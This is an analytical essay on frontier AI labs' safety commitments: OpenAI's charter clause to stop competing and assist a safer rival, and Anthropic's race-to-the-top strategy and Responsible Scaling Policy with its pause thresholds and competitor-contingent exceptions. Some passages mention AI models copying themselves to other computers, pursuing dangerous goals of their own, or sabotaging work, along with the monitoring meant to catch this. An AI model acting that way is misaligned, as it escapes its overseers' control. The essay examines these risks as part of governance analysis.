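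The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk rules would allow it. Halting releases would partly fulfill the charter's commitment to stop competing, but the published terms don't give the committee power to make OpenAI help a competitor.

The Foundation would also have to approve a merger or a sale of major assets. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it must give the state at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

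But the two boards have almost the same members. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also directors of the company. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026. The other nine would be deciding for the nonprofit while also owing duties to the business that the decision would damage.

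The Foundation has money at stake as well. After the restructuring it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and had a right to more shares if the company's value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this right gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution. The right would probably become worthless if the company stopped competing.

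Other shareholders could resist by removing directors, but this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Microsoft owned 27% of the company in February 2026, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, and employees and other investors owned the shares that Microsoft and the Foundation did not. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation kept its 26%, the others would need about nine-tenths of their combined votes to remove a director against its wishes. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors could make the decision very unpleasant, but they would struggle to reverse it quickly without the Foundation's agreement.

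### Competition law

In the United States, a company can generally leave a market on its own, but agreeing with a competitor to stop competing is legally much riskier. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and one leading AI company's promise to another to stay out of the market would be an obvious target for an antitrust challenge.

Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. OpenAI's reason for stopping would be rather similar, because the purpose of the clause is to end a competition that has become unsafe.

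A merger would come under the Clayton Act, which bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies have to notify the government of large mergers and keep the two businesses separate during its review, and a full investigation can take many months. If the leader was only two months ahead, the review could easily outlast its lead.

Acting two years before AGI would reduce this problem, and a government that shared OpenAI's fears could approve the deal quickly or change the law. OpenAI could also stop competing without any agreement and publish its safety research. That would be legally simpler, but OpenAI would lose the chance to get the leader to slow down in return.

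### Did 2026 meet the trigger?

The charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, has arguably been met, or very nearly. By April 2025 Altman had said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term, and that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". "Probably" presumably means better than even, and the term ends in January 2029, just over two years from now (December 2026).

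Altman's forecast was not limited to OpenAI, so any other leading company that is about as far along should have a similar chance of success in two years. Anthropic is the natural candidate, and most of OpenAI's board was open to its leadership in 2023. On this argument, OpenAI's own forecast and its directors' past judgment meet most of the clause's requirements.

The best reply is that the rival has to come close to AGI before OpenAI does. If both companies have a 60% chance of success within two years, neither has clearly come close first. Public rankings can't settle who is ahead because they leave out unreleased models. OpenAI also said only that the two-year figure "might" be a typical trigger, so reaching it does not automatically oblige the company to stop.

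The forecast also doesn't give any particular company's chance of success. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI by the deadline. If at most one of three equally matched companies could succeed by then, each would have a 20% chance. If they are likely to succeed within months of one another, each could have a chance above 50%, but then OpenAI would be as close to AGI as its rivals.

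This reply is right about the wording, so 2026 probably didn't meet the full condition, even if AGI was close enough. But read this way, the clause has a serious weakness. Suppose a rival is two months ahead and both companies progress at the same speed. The rival passes the two-year mark two months before OpenAI does, so OpenAI would have two months to notice this, confirm it and act on it before it could say that it was equally close.

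If a rival leads by a year, OpenAI can see much more easily that it is behind, but the rival already has a year to spare and gains less if OpenAI stops competing. The clause is most useful in a close race, where OpenAI would find it hardest to establish that the clause's condition had been met.

### The charter after the restructuring

OpenAI did not mention keeping the charter when it first announced its restructuring plan in December 2024. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, negotiated changes to the plan and said in October 2025 that they would not object to the revised plan.

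One of Delaware's conditions was that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's agreement requires the company to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use". Neither requirement singles out the stop-and-assist clause, but both states accepted a charter that contained it.

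Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI had recommitted itself to the clause, but that the promise did not legally bind the company because OpenAI had left it out of the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. The attorneys general can still enforce their own agreements with OpenAI, and disputes over California's go to a San Francisco court. A state could perhaps argue that a company which ignored the clause was no longer using the charter's principles. The state would then have to persuade a judge that a rival was value-aligned and close to AGI, terms that OpenAI never defined.

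The California agreement does not clearly protect the charter's wording either. It refers to the charter "as published" on OpenAI's website, which could mean the October 2025 text or whatever the page contains later. The 21-day notice rule covers changes to the company's mission and control but does not list changes to the charter. Delaware asked more broadly for notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but OpenAI might dispute whether a charter edit counts as one.

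Musk's lawsuit did not clear this up. His lawyers told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to make their technology open source or put safety first, as its "founding charter" required (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). These complaints were about the purpose of Musk's early donations, not a duty to help a rival. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the donations came without conditions and that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

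On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict therefore left open whether the clause is legally binding.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April, three weeks before the verdict, OpenAI published a new statement of its guiding principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and none of the five includes a promise to stop competing and help a safer rival.

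Under resilience, Altman writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Such a period could produce a longer delay than the stop-and-assist clause, because several companies might wait together. But it is a much weaker commitment, because Altman gives no example of what would start such a period, and OpenAI would remain a competitor when it ended.

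The two approaches also differ on who should have the most advanced AI. The stop-and-assist clause would concentrate talent and computing power in one trusted project, whereas Altman's first principle is to resist the concentration of power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its November 2026 proposal for shared safety standards, too supports competition as a protection against concentrated power. The charter itself promised to avoid unduly concentrating power, so it contained some of this tension from the beginning.

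Desmarais reported the April principles as meaning that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may prove true in practice, but Altman's statement does not mention the charter or withdraw any part of it, and the clause was still on OpenAI's charter page on 16 August 2026. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but his statement gives no reason for leaving out the promise to help a safer rival.

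## Stay among the leaders to influence how others behave

In the "Technical leadership" section of its charter, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to deal with AGI's effects on society. It did not explain why advocacy would fall short. Presumably governments and other developers listen more to a company that builds the technology than to one that only comments on it.

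Anthropic's founders still accepted this argument when they left OpenAI. Seven former employees started the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). They then built a frontier developer of their own, hoping to start a *race to the top*, Anthropic's name for competition in which developers copy one another's better safety practices.

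### Why safety researchers want frontier models

Anthropic's early case for this plan was largely about research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need the largest models because some dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers would also need to study them closely to prove it.

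Anthropic thought that buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers have to examine a model's inner workings and change how it is trained. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because anyone can now do both with an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier. Outsiders still can't study the newest systems or watch a frontier company train them.

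Anthropic saw that safety researchers who build frontier models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that if they were too cautious, the most careful people would be studying systems far behind the frontier. It tried to limit the harm by keeping most of its capabilities research unpublished.

### Four ways to influence a competitor

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei puts more weight on changing how competitors behave. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, shows that a company can afford it, and relies on market pressure to make others follow. He stresses that this "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

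Amodei's clearest example is recruitment. Frontier companies compete for the same researchers, and many candidates have several offers. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This can work only if candidates can see the practice from outside and a rival would rather copy it than keep losing people. A rival might also satisfy candidates with a published policy that it doesn't follow very closely. And Anthropic has to be somewhere top researchers would want to work anyway, which is probably the main reason it has to be near the front.

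Customers sometimes have a similar effect, according to Amodei. A bank that wants to use a model with confidential records may switch to a supplier with better security, which gives the old supplier a reason to improve. But customers mostly pay to protect themselves, and many safeguards protect other people, so the market can also reward weaker safeguards. In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei saying that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company.

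Publishing a safety method is more direct, because other developers can use it without repeating the research. They have more reason to trust it if it has already worked on a frontier model. Methods that also improve the product are the most likely to spread, and these can speed up the whole field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made chatbots better behaved but also much more useful. People in AI safety still argue about whether it was safety research, though Anthropic believes it was.

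Influence on the law takes longer. If a company voluntarily adopts a safeguard and shows that it is affordable, legislators can then require it of everyone without guessing whether it is feasible, and the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage. A leading company can also tell officials about dangerous capabilities before anyone else has seen them. But it has a great deal of money at stake, so officials have good reason to be wary of its advice.

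### How much of a lead the plan needs

Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which he calls it "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. Anthropic has sometimes made a stronger claim. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI complained that it had responded to a White House accord on superintelligence by saying "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. The comment is also hard to reconcile with his view that a company in second place still has some influence.

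If Amodei is right about second place, the plan can survive a small lead or none at all. Suppose that a company keeps most of its influence until it is B months behind the leader. If it starts L months ahead and delays for T months while its rivals continue at full speed, it stays influential as long as

T < L + B.

With a two-month lead and a B of four months, the company can accept a four-month delay. Its nearest rival passes it after two months and is two months ahead by the end, which would ruin a plan that depended on staying in front. But good researchers still want to work at the company, and legislators still consult it. Any laws it has helped to pass stay in force whatever its position. Nobody has measured B, and influence probably fades gradually instead of vanishing in a particular month.

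The plan still conflicts with slowing down. After that delay the company has only two months of room left, so a second four-month delay would take it out of the leading group. The company loses some influence with every month it waits, and managers can always argue that they will need that influence later for something more important. Karnofsky's Magma knew roughly when it would stop and use its lead, but a company that wants influence has no planned time to do so. It could easily go at full speed through the most dangerous period while waiting for a better time to slow down.

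The conflict disappears if competitors slow down too. A company could try to set the example, because others can copy a delay as well as a safeguard, but a delay usually sets them back much more. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its rivals' response will be a good test of the plan.

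Besides causing the acceleration that Amodei admits, the argument for influence can lead people to start competing companies. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders then distrusted OpenAI. Both groups had a reasonable case that they would improve the industry, but each added a well-funded company to the race.

### What other companies and governments adopted

The best evidence of influence concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

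The three policies had similar structures. Each company listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set levels at which it would need to respond. The policies differed more in the responses they planned. OpenAI's first version ruled out releasing a model still rated "high" risk after safeguards were added, and ruled out further development of one rated "critical". Google DeepMind promised to draw up a response plan when tests showed that a model was nearing a threshold.

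Anthropic published first, but that doesn't prove the others copied it, because governments were putting pressure on all three. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind released its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one. The idea also wasn't Anthropic's alone, since the evaluation group now called METR was promoting responsible scaling policies the same month Anthropic published its own.

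Anthropic has good evidence that it wasn't just responding to the summits. In March 2023 it was already planning to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. The evidence that its rivals imitated it is weaker. They acted when governments were already asking them to, and their frameworks used different risk categories and scales rather than copying some arbitrary detail of Anthropic's policy. Most likely, Anthropic gave governments a working example that made it easier to ask everyone for something similar. It did influence its rivals this way, but only because governments applied the pressure.

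Anthropic also says that some companies have added filters for bioweapon-related content similar to those it put in place in May 2025. OpenAI activated stronger biological safeguards in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. This looks more like a parallel response than imitation, because two months is little time to copy such a system, both companies' models were becoming more capable in biology at about the same time, and OpenAI's own framework already called for safeguards.

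California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act also call on frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Developers still choose many of their own thresholds, so these rules have spread Anthropic's transparency practices more than its original promise to stop if safeguards fell short.

Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Its record on SB 1047, an earlier California bill, is more mixed. In 2024 it asked legislators to drop pre-harm enforcement from the bill, though it later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

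Anthropic's most ambitious hope was that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act together. The company admits that this did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. If rivals follow Anthropic's example on safety rules, they may also loosen their rules when it does.

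### Did Anthropic intend to stay behind the frontier?

Critics say that Anthropic once intended not to push the frontier of AI capabilities and then abandoned that intention. Its public statements were fairly modest, and in the two described here it didn't promise to stay behind. In an early podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models much bigger than other organisations were building, and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In *Core views*, the company wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

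People who talked to Amodei privately remembered something firmer. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, came away with the impression that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier when it released a model. The pseudonymous writer Gwern described a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left a similar impression, that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first.

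Anthropic gave investors a more aggressive message in a leaked pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This doesn't strictly contradict what Gwern heard, because a company can be far ahead in its research without releasing its best models.

In March 2024, however, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its peers on most common tests. The comparison was with the year-old original GPT-4. A newer version of GPT-4 beat Claude 3 Opus on every test for which both had published scores, so the release probably did little to advance the frontier. Anthropic's position was much clearer by September 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the AI race.

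Some Anthropic employees replied that the company had never made an explicit commitment. One researcher wrote that, before joining, he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. Others reportedly said that holding back might have been a general priority for a while, but never a policy. Amodei said in 2026 that the race to the top had always been the strategy, and that he had repeatedly learned how much more effective it is at the frontier.

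The evidence suggests that Anthropic at first intended to hold back, never publicly promised to, and later changed course without clearly saying so. That is less serious than breaking a public promise. But a company that hopes to lead by example needs people to trust it, and some may have invested or taken jobs there because of an assurance that no longer held.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

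On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building its successors, while racing to achieve it first. They say the company uses safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

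More than 1,000 people had signed the MisAnthropic Statement by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart. But Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, notes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed too, so a signature doesn't imply support for slowing down.

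The signatories' case is strongest where they agree with Amodei. He says a reputation for responsible practices attracts staff who help Anthropic build better models. That reputation therefore speeds up the technology Anthropic warns about, and the company can justify almost any speed by the influence it hopes to gain. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

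Whether this argument is right depends partly on what the industry would have been like without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. OpenAI and Google would almost certainly have continued developing AI, perhaps more slowly and perhaps with weaker safeguards.

Amodei had answered most of these charges in October, when Calvin made similar ones. As evidence of racing, Calvin cited deals for $500 billion of computing power and said that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. This is a weak defence, because the critics object that Anthropic's ordinary business speeds up AI. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.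 But Amodei's November essay moves towards the critics' position by proposing legal limits on AI self-improvement.

Amodei responded to the charge that safety is only branding by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost, including the strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a great deal, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

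Amodei defends the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility, and Anthropic argues that no company could meet the strictest safeguards on its own. It is unfair to say that Anthropic made the February 2026 revision "quietly", because it explained the revision in a long public post. Critics have a better case when they say the company did not properly acknowledge some earlier changes.

The charge of self-serving lobbying is partly about a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Karpf argues more broadly that Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage over competitors. A company that sincerely believed in the race to the top would also want laws requiring what it already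 does, so wanting such laws doesn't show that its motives are selfish. But that belief doesn't explain as well why the bill would override state laws.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this answered particular objections but missed what was wrong with circulating the bill at all. The next day Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and took responsibility.

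## Pause when a model nears a danger threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it hoped others would copy, began as an *if-then commitment*. This is a promise to apply set safeguards, or to pause, if a model reaches a *danger threshold*, which is a set level of dangerous capability. A company with such a commitment decides years in advance, before it knows whether it will be ahead by then, whereas Karnofsky's Magma decides to slow down once it sees dangerous systems coming.

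### From a test to a pause

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for *autonomous replication and adaptation*, which roughly means that a model can copy itself to other computers, keep itself running there and get around obstacles without human help. To find out how close a model was, Anthropic's researchers would give it tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. They also had to try seriously to draw out its full ability, because a model that fails a badly run test may still be dangerous.

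If a model did well enough on the tasks, Anthropic had to protect it to a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 protections include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. If these were not ready, Anthropic had to pause until they were.

Anthropic tested its models at intervals, so a model could in principle become dangerous between two tests. The original remedy, mentioned in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was a sixfold buffer. The tests were supposed to trigger an alarm while a model was still a factor of six below the danger threshold in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a model narrowly avoided triggering the alarm and Anthropic tested again after effective compute had grown fourfold, the alarm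 would go off with the model still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

An example in the policy's current version helps convert these factors into months. In it, a developer triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of six in about ten months and by a factor of 1.5 in about two. Anthropic would therefore have between two and ten months' warning, depending on when it ran the tests.

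The scheme was hard to carry out. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with any confidence. It also turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first described did not need ASL-3 protection. That may well have been correct, since the original threshold was a placeholder. But a company can avoid pausing if it can redefine a threshold as its models approach it.

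### Why promise in advance

An if-then commitment places almost no burden on a company until danger is near, because the company can train and sell models at full speed as long as the tests find nothing. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can therefore support the same promise. Each of them expects a pause only when they expect the danger, whether that is next year or decades away.

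The promise also gives people inside the company a reason to prepare. If managers know they can't release the next model without better security, the security team is much more likely to get the money and staff it asks for. Anthropic counts this pressure among the policy's past successes.

If people know in advance when a company is supposed to pause, governments can plan for it, customers can arrange for a delay, and employees can object if the company carries on regardless. An actual pause would also be a strong warning because it costs the company money. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a pause could have prompted other developers and governments to act together.

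### Fitting the pause inside a lead

A company that gets enough warning may not have to pause at all, because it can build the safeguards while its models are still below the threshold. Suppose that the safeguards take S months to build and the tests give W months of warning. The company has to stop for only S − W months, so it stays ahead if

S − W < L,

where L is its lead. If the safeguards take six months and the warning comes ten months ahead, there is no pause. With two months' warning the pause lasts four months, which is too long for a company with a three-month lead.

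Early warning can therefore partly substitute for a lead, but the warning gets shorter as progress speeds up. If AI doubled the pace of progress in the earlier example, Anthropic would have one to five months instead of two to ten. AI might also speed up work on some safeguards, but those that depend on people, buildings and hardware would probably speed up much less.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows S for the most dangerous thresholds. Building filters to block questions about biological weapons is an engineering project with a rough schedule, but showing that a highly capable model has no dangerous goals may require scientific discoveries. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says that the strictest security standards aren't currently possible. A company can't know whether a pause of unknown length will outlast its lead, so promising to pause means promising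 to give up the lead if necessary. A company that believes the world is safer with it in front will be reluctant to keep that promise.

### The pause promise and its exceptions

For more than two years, Anthropic described its policy in terms that sounded absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep risks acceptable.

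Anthropic's policy always had an exception for rivals, but at first it was very narrow. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it. Neither ordinary competition nor a merely careless rival would have qualified.

Anthropic broadened the exception in a footnote to the second version of its policy. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It promised that it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. Williams and Freund, who describe both exceptions, point out that the footnote made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

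This was a large change. If Anthropic had reached a threshold one month ahead of a careless rival and needed four months to build the safeguards, the 2023 policy would have required it to pause and let the rival overtake it, but from October 2024 it could have gone ahead. Most readers seem to have kept thinking the pause was unconditional, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

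### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic moved the condition from a footnote to the centre of the policy. A table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists two sets of safeguards for each danger threshold. Anthropic expects to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do, and thinks every frontier developer should carry out the second. It says it cannot commit to the second set on its own, because a company that paused by itself might fall behind less careful ones.

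For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's own commitments are close to its recommendations for the industry. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects these to meet its recommendation.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its plans for itself differ much more for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of all critical development work, use AI systems to search those logs for threats, test alignment regularly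 and publish reports.

All of this work is useful, but if Anthropic does it and still finds that the risk is too high, nothing in its own column requires it to stop. The old commitment's trigger remains, but it now requires Anthropic to make an effort rather than to reach a standard.

Under the previous version of the policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already started to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the new policy requires it to publish a full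 risk report every three to six months. But finding a risk unacceptable in a report doesn't prevent the company from taking it.

### What Appendix A promises

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 12 November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examined how it applied to Anthropic's latest models. The policy's Appendix A sets out *competitor-contingent commitments*, safety promises that apply only when rivals are in a stated position.

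The most important one is headed "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then be able to argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations. Until it can, it will delay development and deployment as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This is probably the closest any frontier developer has come to writing Greenblatt's Plan C into its rules.

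A model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that was very good at designing viruses but poor at AI research would not trigger this promise, however far ahead Anthropic was. Anthropic's models reach the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

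Anthropic has tried several times to define that doubling. It means twice the progress in a year, which requires more than doubling each researcher's output, because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double the results. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI merely keeps overall progress from slowing.

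On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. In the passage Zinner quotes, the company explained that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about a trend rather than a single model.

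Appendix A covers models that Anthropic is about to develop as well as those it already has. Anthropic has therefore met the promise's capability condition, or is very close to it. Whether it must delay depends almost entirely on what it knows about its competitors.

Even people with access to the data find it hard to judge whether the threshold has been crossed. The evaluation group METR read Anthropic's unredacted August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

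Anthropic leaves some of the promise's most important words undefined. It doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or as a "significant" lead, and it decides for itself whether its evidence is clear. It also sets a higher standard for starting a delay than for ending one. It needs clear evidence that no rival is close before it starts a delay, but it can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A credible rumour about a rival's unreleased model might be enough to change that belief.

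Anthropic will also delay for at most L − s months, where L is its lead and s is the smallest lead it considers significant, both in months. With a six-month lead and an s of two, the maximum delay is four months. If the safety argument takes five, Anthropic may resume development without having finished it. The remaining s months of lead resemble the reserve in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap. The roadmap would have the company use that reserve to build later systems carefully, but Anthropic doesn't commit to any particular use of its own.

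The next promise, "Competitors have strong safety measures", could require Anthropic to delay even if it were in second or third place. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it can. Its weakness is that it no longer applies if even one of these competitors is careless, or is careful but doesn't publish enough to prove it.

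Under the third promise, "General upleveling", Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is much better than its own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. This puts Anthropic's part in the race to the top into a written rule. The promise isn't limited to highly capable models, so it could apply often, but it doesn't necessarily involve any delay.

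Appendix A doesn't require a delay if a rival may be close behind and hasn't shown that it is careful. Anthropic addresses this situation in one sentence, saying it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It added the sentence in April 2026, after readers had asked about the February version, and described it as clarifying a freedom it already had. Any company is free to pause, so the sentence only obliges Anthropic to consider doing so. But it makes it harder for managers to argue that the policy prevents a pause or that pausing would go against company strategy.

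### Clear lead, unclear lead and near tie

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, needs four months to make a strong safety argument, and considers two months the smallest significant lead.

If its closest competitor is clearly nine months behind, Anthropic must delay. If the argument takes four months to finish, Anthropic is still five months ahead. If it would take eight, Anthropic must work on it for seven months, until its lead has shrunk to two, and can then proceed without the argument. The promise produces a lot of safety work in this case, though not necessarily a safe model.

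Suppose Anthropic thinks its closest competitor is between one and nine months behind. It lacks clear evidence that its competitors won't catch up soon, so the rule doesn't require it to delay, even if the closest one is actually nine months behind. This is probably the usual situation, since companies know little about one another's unreleased models. The rule also gives Anthropic a slight reason not to find out more, since better information could oblige it to stop. Evaluators working inside several companies could reduce the uncertainty if the companies let them share at least a rough comparison.

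In a near tie, with a rival perhaps a month behind, the promise about being in the lead doesn't apply. If every close rival can demonstrate strong safety measures, Anthropic has to match them. Otherwise it only has to carry out its own plans and explain its decision. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models would pose much of the same risk anyway, the risk report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. When Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

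Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" to explain why he considered a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model very substantial. He presented the delay as voluntary, so a company in a tight race can wait for a while without a rule requiring it.

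### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

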